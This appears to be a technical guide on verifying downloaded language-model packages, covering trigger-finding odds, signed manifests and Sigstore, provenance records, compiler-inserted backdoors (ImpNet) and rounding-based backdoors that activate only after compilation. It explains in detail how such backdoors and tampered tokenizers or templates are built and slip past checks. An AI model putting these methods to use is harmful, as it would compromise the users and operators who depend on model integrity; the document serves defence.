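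Substitution can locate the cause of a fault only if the tester has a prompt that produces it. On prompts without the trigger, a backdoored part gives the same results as a clean one.

### Why random prompts rarely find a trigger

If a trigger occurs in a share p of prompts, the probability that at least one of n independent prompts contains it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a trigger occurs once in a million prompts, an engineer who tests 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it (P = 1 − 0.999999^10,000).

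| Frequency of the trigger | Chance that 10,000 prompts include it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | About 3 billion |

In llama.cpp's own measurements, the Q4_K_M version of Llama 3.1 8B generated about 72 tokens per second. At that speed, three million answers of 100 tokens each would take 48 days, though a server that handles many requests at once would be much faster. An application with a million prompts a day would receive the trigger about once a day.

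The tester also has to notice the payload. If the payload works 90 per cent of the time and the tester recognises half of the false answers, the 1 per cent chance falls to about 0.45 per cent. Attackers can choose triggers that suit their intended victims, so prompts from the application's own logs make a better test than prompts from a public collection.

Behavioural tests are much better at finding faults that affect many answers, such as the wrong chat template or careless compression. If a fault affects one prompt in 100, a test of 300 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of including an affected one.

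### When there are no trusted parts

For a new architecture, the publisher's custom code may be the only implementation. The engineer can still use it to check a redistributor's copy, but not to check the publisher. If the published description is detailed enough, the engineer could write a separate implementation and compare its scores with the original's on ordinary prompts. If the scores agree, the new implementation is probably correct, and it contains no hidden branch because the engineer wrote it. This is a lot of work, so waiting until a major library supports the architecture may be better.

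Some models are available only from a redistributor, because the original is no longer online or the redistributor doesn't name it. If the engineer can identify the model's family, they can take the architecture, tokenizer and template from another publisher's model in that family, which leaves only the weights unverified.

A copy from an unrelated redistributor can partly replace the missing original. If both redistributors used the same program and options, their tensors should match, and a match is good evidence that neither of them altered the weights, though it proves much less if both started from the same altered file. If only one person has published a fine-tuned model, there is no second copy to compare, so the engineer has to treat that person as the original publisher.

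If the original publisher is dishonest, rebuilding the package or repeating the conversion preserves any backdoor in the weights. The engineer can still replace some other parts, for example by using a library's own implementation of the architecture or a tokenizer from another publisher in the family, but has nothing to compare the weights with. Searching the weights for a trigger, as Khilar did, might help, but there is little evidence that this works on a model with eight billion parameters.

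## Signing the whole package and protecting it after the check

An engineer who compares files with a reference copy assumes that the copy came from the publisher. A digital signature lets the engineer test that assumption. A signed list of digests can also replace the reference copy, because the engineer can use it to check files from any source.

### What digests, signatures and provenance records prove

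Matching digests show that two files are identical, but not who made them. A redistributor who alters a file can publish the altered file's digest beside it, and the two will match.

A manifest lists the files in a package with a digest for each. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes a listed file, its digest no longer matches the manifest, and changing the manifest as well makes the signature check fail.

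The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, describes three kinds of signed claim:

| Claim | What the signer states | What the user still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model has this digest | That the signer's files were harmless |
| Provenance | This process made the model from these inputs | That the signer really used them |
| Property | The model has, for example, this test score | That the score is correct |

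An engineer can check an integrity claim by recomputing the digests. For the other two kinds of claim, the signature proves only who made the claim. The Coalition therefore says users should choose whose claims to trust, and stop trusting anyone who makes a false one.

If an insider alters a model between training and publication, a signature made at publication covers the altered files. The Coalition therefore recommends signing the model both after training and at publication.

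### Why a list of weight files isn't enough

Suppose the redistributor of the eight-billion-parameter chat model has changed one string in `tokenizer.json`, as Divyanshu did with Phi-4. The engineer has a manifest with the publisher's valid signature, but it lists only the weights (the digests here are invented and shortened):

```
model-00001-of-00004.safetensors   3b1f
model-00002-of-00004.safetensors   a07c
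model-00003-of-00004.safetensors   68e2
model-00004-of-00004.safetensors   d914
```

All four digests match, so the package passes. This manifest would catch the change:

```
chat_template.jinja                91c4
config.json                        0d7a
generation_config.json             e52b
model-00001-of-00004.safetensors   3b1f
model-00002-of-00004.safetensors   a07c
model-00003-of-00004.safetensors   68e2
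model-00004-of-00004.safetensors   d914
model.safetensors.index.json       c80e
tokenizer.json                     5a96
tokenizer_config.json              f213
any other file                     reject
```

The last line stops an attacker from adding a file. Without it, someone could add a `special_tokens_map.json` or a Python file such as `None.py`, and every listed digest would still match. If the model needs custom code, the manifest must list each Python file. Code that `auto_map` fetches from a second repository needs its own manifest.

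A digest of a whole GGUF file covers the tokenizer and chat template, but a digest of the tensor data alone leaves them out, as the first manifest does.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for such manifests in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets together. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the package.

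The program that implements the format computes a digest for every file, or for pieces of very large files, and signs the resulting list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the signature file as a set of layers. The innermost layer is a statement that pairs each file with its digest. An envelope holds this statement and its signature, and an outer bundle adds the information users need to check it. To verify a package, the program checks the signature, recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the signed list.

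By default, the program signs the whole directory except for Git-related files, as PyPI's *rh model signing* explains. Signers can exclude more files. The example in Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation leaves out `README.md`, which is harmless because no loading library runs it, but a publisher could exclude `tokenizer.json` in the same way. The engineer should therefore read the list of signed files, because a success message doesn't show which files the signature covers.

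Users can weaken the check too. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the `--ignore_unsigned_files` option makes the program ignore files in the directory that are not in the manifest. This is convenient when other software has left files there, but it removes the protection against added files.

*Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, a draft proposal by ralphbean, would exclude signature files and some other records from model signatures by default. It lists the patterns `*.sig`, `*.sigstore.json` and `claims.jsonl`. People could then add signed claims later without breaking the first signature. This is safe as long as the loading software never reads files with those names as part of the model.

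### Binding a signature to a name

The format accepts ordinary keys and certificates, but a stolen key lets an attacker sign malicious files until someone notices. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the signer instead logs in through an identity provider, such as a company's login system, and receives a certificate that expires soon afterwards. The certificate names the account, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log.

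The engineer has to give the verification program both the expected account and the expected login service. IBM signs its Granite models, and its *Signature verification* tells users to require the account `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` and IBM's login service. Anyone can obtain a valid Sigstore signature under their own name, so a valid signature from an unexpected account doesn't show that IBM signed the package. The engineer should get the expected account name from the publisher's website, because an attacker can edit the instructions inside a package.

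Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default. A publisher could still sign two versions of a model and send one to a chosen victim, and both would pass verification. Sigstore's public log would contain both signatures, so someone monitoring it could discover the second version, but Google's claim that the log guarantees every user the same model is slightly too strong.

### Who signs and who checks

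Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM still calls its signing of Granite models experimental. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the format, says Google's Kaggle is also adopting it.

NVIDIA and IBM tell users to run a separate verification command after downloading a model. An engineer who skips it can load an altered package without a warning. Google said in 2025 that it planned to build the signing library into the upload process of model hubs. Users would still have to verify the files themselves, since a check at upload can't detect later changes.

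Under NVIDIA's instructions, the user downloads the model, its signature and the certificate for checking it from NVIDIA's own online service. Someone who took control of that service could replace all three. An engineer who keeps the certificate from an earlier download, or gets it from another source, would notice the replacement.

Holmes (2026), in *Tampered Tokenizers*, describes software that stops a model from starting in Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, if verification fails. Holmes, who works for a security consultancy that sells help with such systems, says that the signing technology is ready for production and that the problem is inconsistent adoption. Three of his four examples of adoption (PyPI, Maven Central and Homebrew) distribute ordinary software, so they are weak evidence of how many models are signed.

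### Bills of materials and guidance

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, ralphbean describes it as an inventory of components, training datasets, foundation models and software dependencies. A provenance record describes how someone combined them.

If a flaw is found in a tokenizer, a company can search its bills of materials for every model that uses that tokenizer. But an entry with only the tokenizer's name wouldn't reveal an edited copy. Each entry needs a digest, and the chat template needs its own entry, as Fogel and Hofman have proposed for CycloneDX.

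The bill of materials needs a signature too, or an attacker could edit it along with the package. Sigstore's *Signing Other Types* advises signing the bill's digest, because including the whole document in the signature would require users to download it for every check.

Industry guidance now names some parts of the package besides the weights. The Coalition for Secure AI's paper lists configuration files and tokenizers among the files that a single signed manifest should cover. It also suggests that a company's deployment policy could forbid pickle files, even from a trusted signer. To counter tampering during packaging, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend signed files, bills of materials, reproducible builds and isolated loaders.

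Neither the Coalition's list nor the one in the OpenSSF announcement mentions chat templates or custom Python code. A manifest of the whole directory covers them anyway, but an engineer who treats either list as complete and writes a manifest from it would leave them out.

### A valid signature on a harmful model

A signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the package is safe, which is the main objection to signing. A publisher can sign a backdoored model, and so can someone who has taken over the publisher's account. The Coalition acknowledges that signing guarantees nothing about a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

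Holmes recommends signing as a defense against tokenizer tampering and calls it the only control that addresses the attack at its source. But in the attack he describes, the attacker uploads a poisoned model to a public repository and waits for people to download it. The attacker can sign that package under a new name. Verification stops the attack only if the engineer has already decided which signers to accept.

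Signing still reduces the number of people the engineer has to trust. Without it, anyone who handles the files between the publisher and the engineer could change them. With a complete manifest and the right name, only the publisher and those with access to its signing account or systems could. The Coalition writes that this "completely" eliminates the risk from a malicious distributor. That is true only when the user verifies every file and the distributor passes the files on unchanged.

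### When a redistributor converts a signed model

Many redistributors change a model's files on purpose, for example by quantizing the model or converting it to GGUF. This produces new files with new digests, so users can't verify them with the publisher's signature.

The redistributor can sign the new file, but that signature only helps detect changes made after signing. One of NVIDIA's examples of a signed model is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's certificate shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. An engineer needs Meta's digests or a provenance record to trace them back to Meta.

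For the four-bit version of the chat model, a useful provenance record would contain:

```
output      chat-8b-Q4_K_M.gguf, digest 7e20
input       publisher's repository, commit 4c9d, manifest digest a1b8
program     llama-quantize, source commit 52f3
options     Q4_K_M, importance matrix digest d35f
signed by   the redistributor
```

The Coalition calls this kind of link between a signed model and its signed source "signature chaining". The chain shows that the redistributor named the publisher's model as the input, but a dishonest redistributor could name that model and use something else.

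The record is still useful because it contains most of what the engineer needs to repeat the conversion. If the redistributor also provides the matrix file and the engineer gets the same output, the engineer no longer has to trust the redistributor's account of the conversion.

### Between the check and the running program

Companies often keep downloaded models in an internal cache, where a file can change after an engineer has verified it. SLSA's *dependency provenance*, a draft from a project that sets standards for software supply chains, describes a record for this situation that includes the dependency's digest and identifies who brought it into the company, on which platform and from which source. An engineer could compare the cached copy with that digest before using it.

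Containers create a similar problem. If the container image includes the model, a signature on the image also covers the model. If the container downloads the model when it starts, the signature doesn't cover it, so the model can be altered while the image's signature remains valid.

Compilation is harder to protect because it turns the verified model into a new program. A compiler combines operations and translates the computation graph into instructions for a particular processor. Two research groups have shown how a backdoor can first appear at this stage.

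### A compiler that adds a backdoor

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) presents an altered version of TVM, a widely used compiler for AI models, that adds a trigger detector and a payload to the model while compiling it. The original package can be clean and have a valid signature, because the backdoor exists only in the compiled program.

The attacker could distribute a compiled model, offer an altered copy of the compiler, or contribute malicious code to the real compiler project. In each case, Clifford and colleagues assume that the attacker controls at least the part of the compiler that handles one type of processor.

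The trigger is a pattern of repetition. The same token has to appear at certain positions and must not appear at the positions between them. The token can be any word, so the attacker can write many different texts that contain the trigger. In one example, the researchers used seven occurrences of "and" with chosen distances between them, and a harmful text passed a content filter. They measure how hard the pattern is to guess with:

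E = log₂(K^Q)

K is the largest distance between two occurrences, and Q is the number of occurrences. With K = 9 and Q = 7, there are 9⁷ patterns, or about 4.8 million, which gives E = 22 bits. The researchers searched Wikipedia for their pattern and found no match, so ordinary test texts are very unlikely to contain it.

A defender who knew the scheme and guessed K and Q could still find the text trigger by testing all 4.8 million patterns, which would take about 80 minutes at 1,000 texts a second. The image version is much stronger. It makes tiny colour changes in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, which gives 300 bits and far too many patterns to test.

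The backdoor worked every time and caused no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The detector requires an exact match, so the result follows from the design.

Clifford and colleagues then examined a compiled BERT model by turning its machine code back into readable code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000, in a program of tens of thousands of lines. The names of the added functions were a clue, but someone distributing a compiled model can remove them. The researchers consider the backdoor practically impossible to find this way without knowing the exact attack.

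They also considered running each image twice, once with slight random noise that would destroy the trigger. A large difference between the two answers would suggest a backdoor. The second run doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

For safety-critical uses, they advise rejecting precompiled models and proprietary compilers that users can't verify. An engineer who follows this advice compiles the model from verified files, using a compiler built from trusted source code. The engineer can also compile the model with two copies of the same compiler version from independent sources and compare the outputs. If the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, any difference needs an explanation. Identical outputs are reassuring, but they wouldn't reveal an alteration present in both copies.

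### A model that changes under an honest compiler

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) altered a model so that it behaves normally until an official, unmodified compiler processes it.

The attack uses the rounding differences that arise when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, the result is 1. Compilers reorder operations to make models faster.

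The differences are normally tiny. Chen and colleagues first tested three ordinary image classifiers with three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. The outputs always differed, by about one millionth at most, but the predicted class was the same for all 100 images in every test.

To exploit these differences, the attacker splits the model at its first activation layer, which passes on some signals and suppresses others. The attack then has three steps:

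1. The attacker designs a small image patch that makes the first part of the model produce larger numbers than clean images do.
2. The attacker looks for a threshold V that falls between the results for triggered images before and after compilation.
3. The attacker fine-tunes the rest of the model to give the correct answer when the signal is below V and the attacker's chosen answer when it is above.

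For a triggered image x′, the second step looks for:

M₁(x′) < V < C₁(x′)

M₁ is the first part of the original model, and C₁ is the same part after compilation. In an invented example, M₁ outputs 5.000000, C₁ outputs 5.000001, and the threshold V lies between them. After the model subtracts V, the activation layer turns the first result into zero but keeps the second above zero. The later layers are trained to magnify that small signal until it changes the answer. The threshold doesn't have to work for every image or every number, and the search first looks for one that separates the two cases at least 95 per cent of the time.

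The table shows how often the trigger produced the chosen class with PyTorch's compiler on a CPU:

| Classifier | Dataset | Before compilation | After compilation | After fine-tuning as a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 100% | 24.4% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 9.9% | 100% | 18.4% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 1.4% | 99.99% | 4.8% |
| ResNet34 | TinyImageNet | 1.9% | 99.9% | Not reported |
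| ResNeXt29 | TinyImageNet | 0.6% | 96.6% | Not reported |

Before compilation, the attack succeeded at a rate close to guessing. After compilation, it succeeded 96.6 to 100 per cent of the time across six classifiers, three compilers and both types of processor, whereas the paper's abstract gives 100 per cent for every case. The original and compiled versions agreed on at least 99.9 per cent of clean images, so an engineer comparing them on ordinary images would see almost no difference.

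The attack also worked on the text classifiers BERT and RoBERTa, succeeding 99 per cent of the time after compilation. Chen and colleagues didn't test a model that generates text.

Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models similar scores to clean ones. The researchers don't report running them on the compiled versions. At least one detector, STRIP, needs only a model's outputs, so an engineer could try it on the compiled models.

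An attacker can also target a single combination of compiler and processor. In a model prepared for PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, the attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time on that combination and about 10.8 per cent of the time, close to guessing, on the other five. Tests on a CPU would therefore miss a backdoor that appears only on the production GPU, so the engineer should test the program that will run in production, on the same type of hardware.

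This attack requires changed weights, whereas ImpNet works with any weights. If the chat model's weights match an honest publisher's, a redistributor can't have used this attack. A signature doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, because the publisher would sign the prepared model.

Chen and colleagues also claim that compilers introduce natural triggers into models nobody has altered. They searched 100 popular image models on Hugging Face and found triggers in 31. For each model, they adjusted an image until the two highest scores were almost equal, so that a rounding difference could change which was higher. They then replaced the less important pixels with random values.

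These triggers are much less useful to an attacker than the planted ones. In one example, the trigger replaced 25,373 pixels, which would be about half of a standard 224-by-224 image. The attacker also can't choose an arbitrary answer, because the method only switches between two nearly tied classes. The result is good evidence that compilation can change individual answers, but weak evidence of backdoors in ordinary models.

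### Verification at load time

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. The second check catches changes made to the model in a cache or container. Reading 16 gigabytes of weights at one gigabyte per second takes 16 seconds, which is acceptable for a server that starts rarely.

The check must cover the same bytes that the software loads. If the program verifies a file and then opens it again, someone could replace it in between. The engineer can avoid this by copying the package to storage that only the verification program can write to, then checking and loading that copy.

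The format lets users verify only the files they need, which saves time when a repository contains the same weights in several formats. Users who do this have to verify one set of weights and also the tokenizer, template, configuration and code that the application will load.

If the application runs a compiled model, the engineer should sign the compiled program after testing it and verify that signature at startup, because the publisher's signature covers only the files that went into the compiler.

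### Attestation of the running system

A program on a compromised server can falsely report that every check succeeded. Remote attestation addresses this with security hardware in the server, which records digests of the software as it starts and signs them with a key that the software can't read. Another computer checks the signature and compares the digests with expected values before it sends any private data.

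For a language model, the record has to include the inference engine, any compiled program, the whole model package and the startup settings. The settings matter because an engine may accept a chat template from a separate file, as in Fogel and colleagues' browser demonstration. A check of the GGUF file alone would then pass even if that template had been tampered with.

Attestation can show that a server started with the approved files, but not that those files are harmless. A record made at startup also doesn't cover later changes in memory, so if an attacker exploits a flaw in the engine an hour later, the digests stay the same. Restarting the server regularly, with a new record each time, limits how long a change that exists only in memory can last.

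Confidential computing uses hardware to protect programs and data. The Coalition treats combining it with model signing as a subject for future research. An engineer can already verify a signed package at startup, but extending that proof to the whole running system takes more work.
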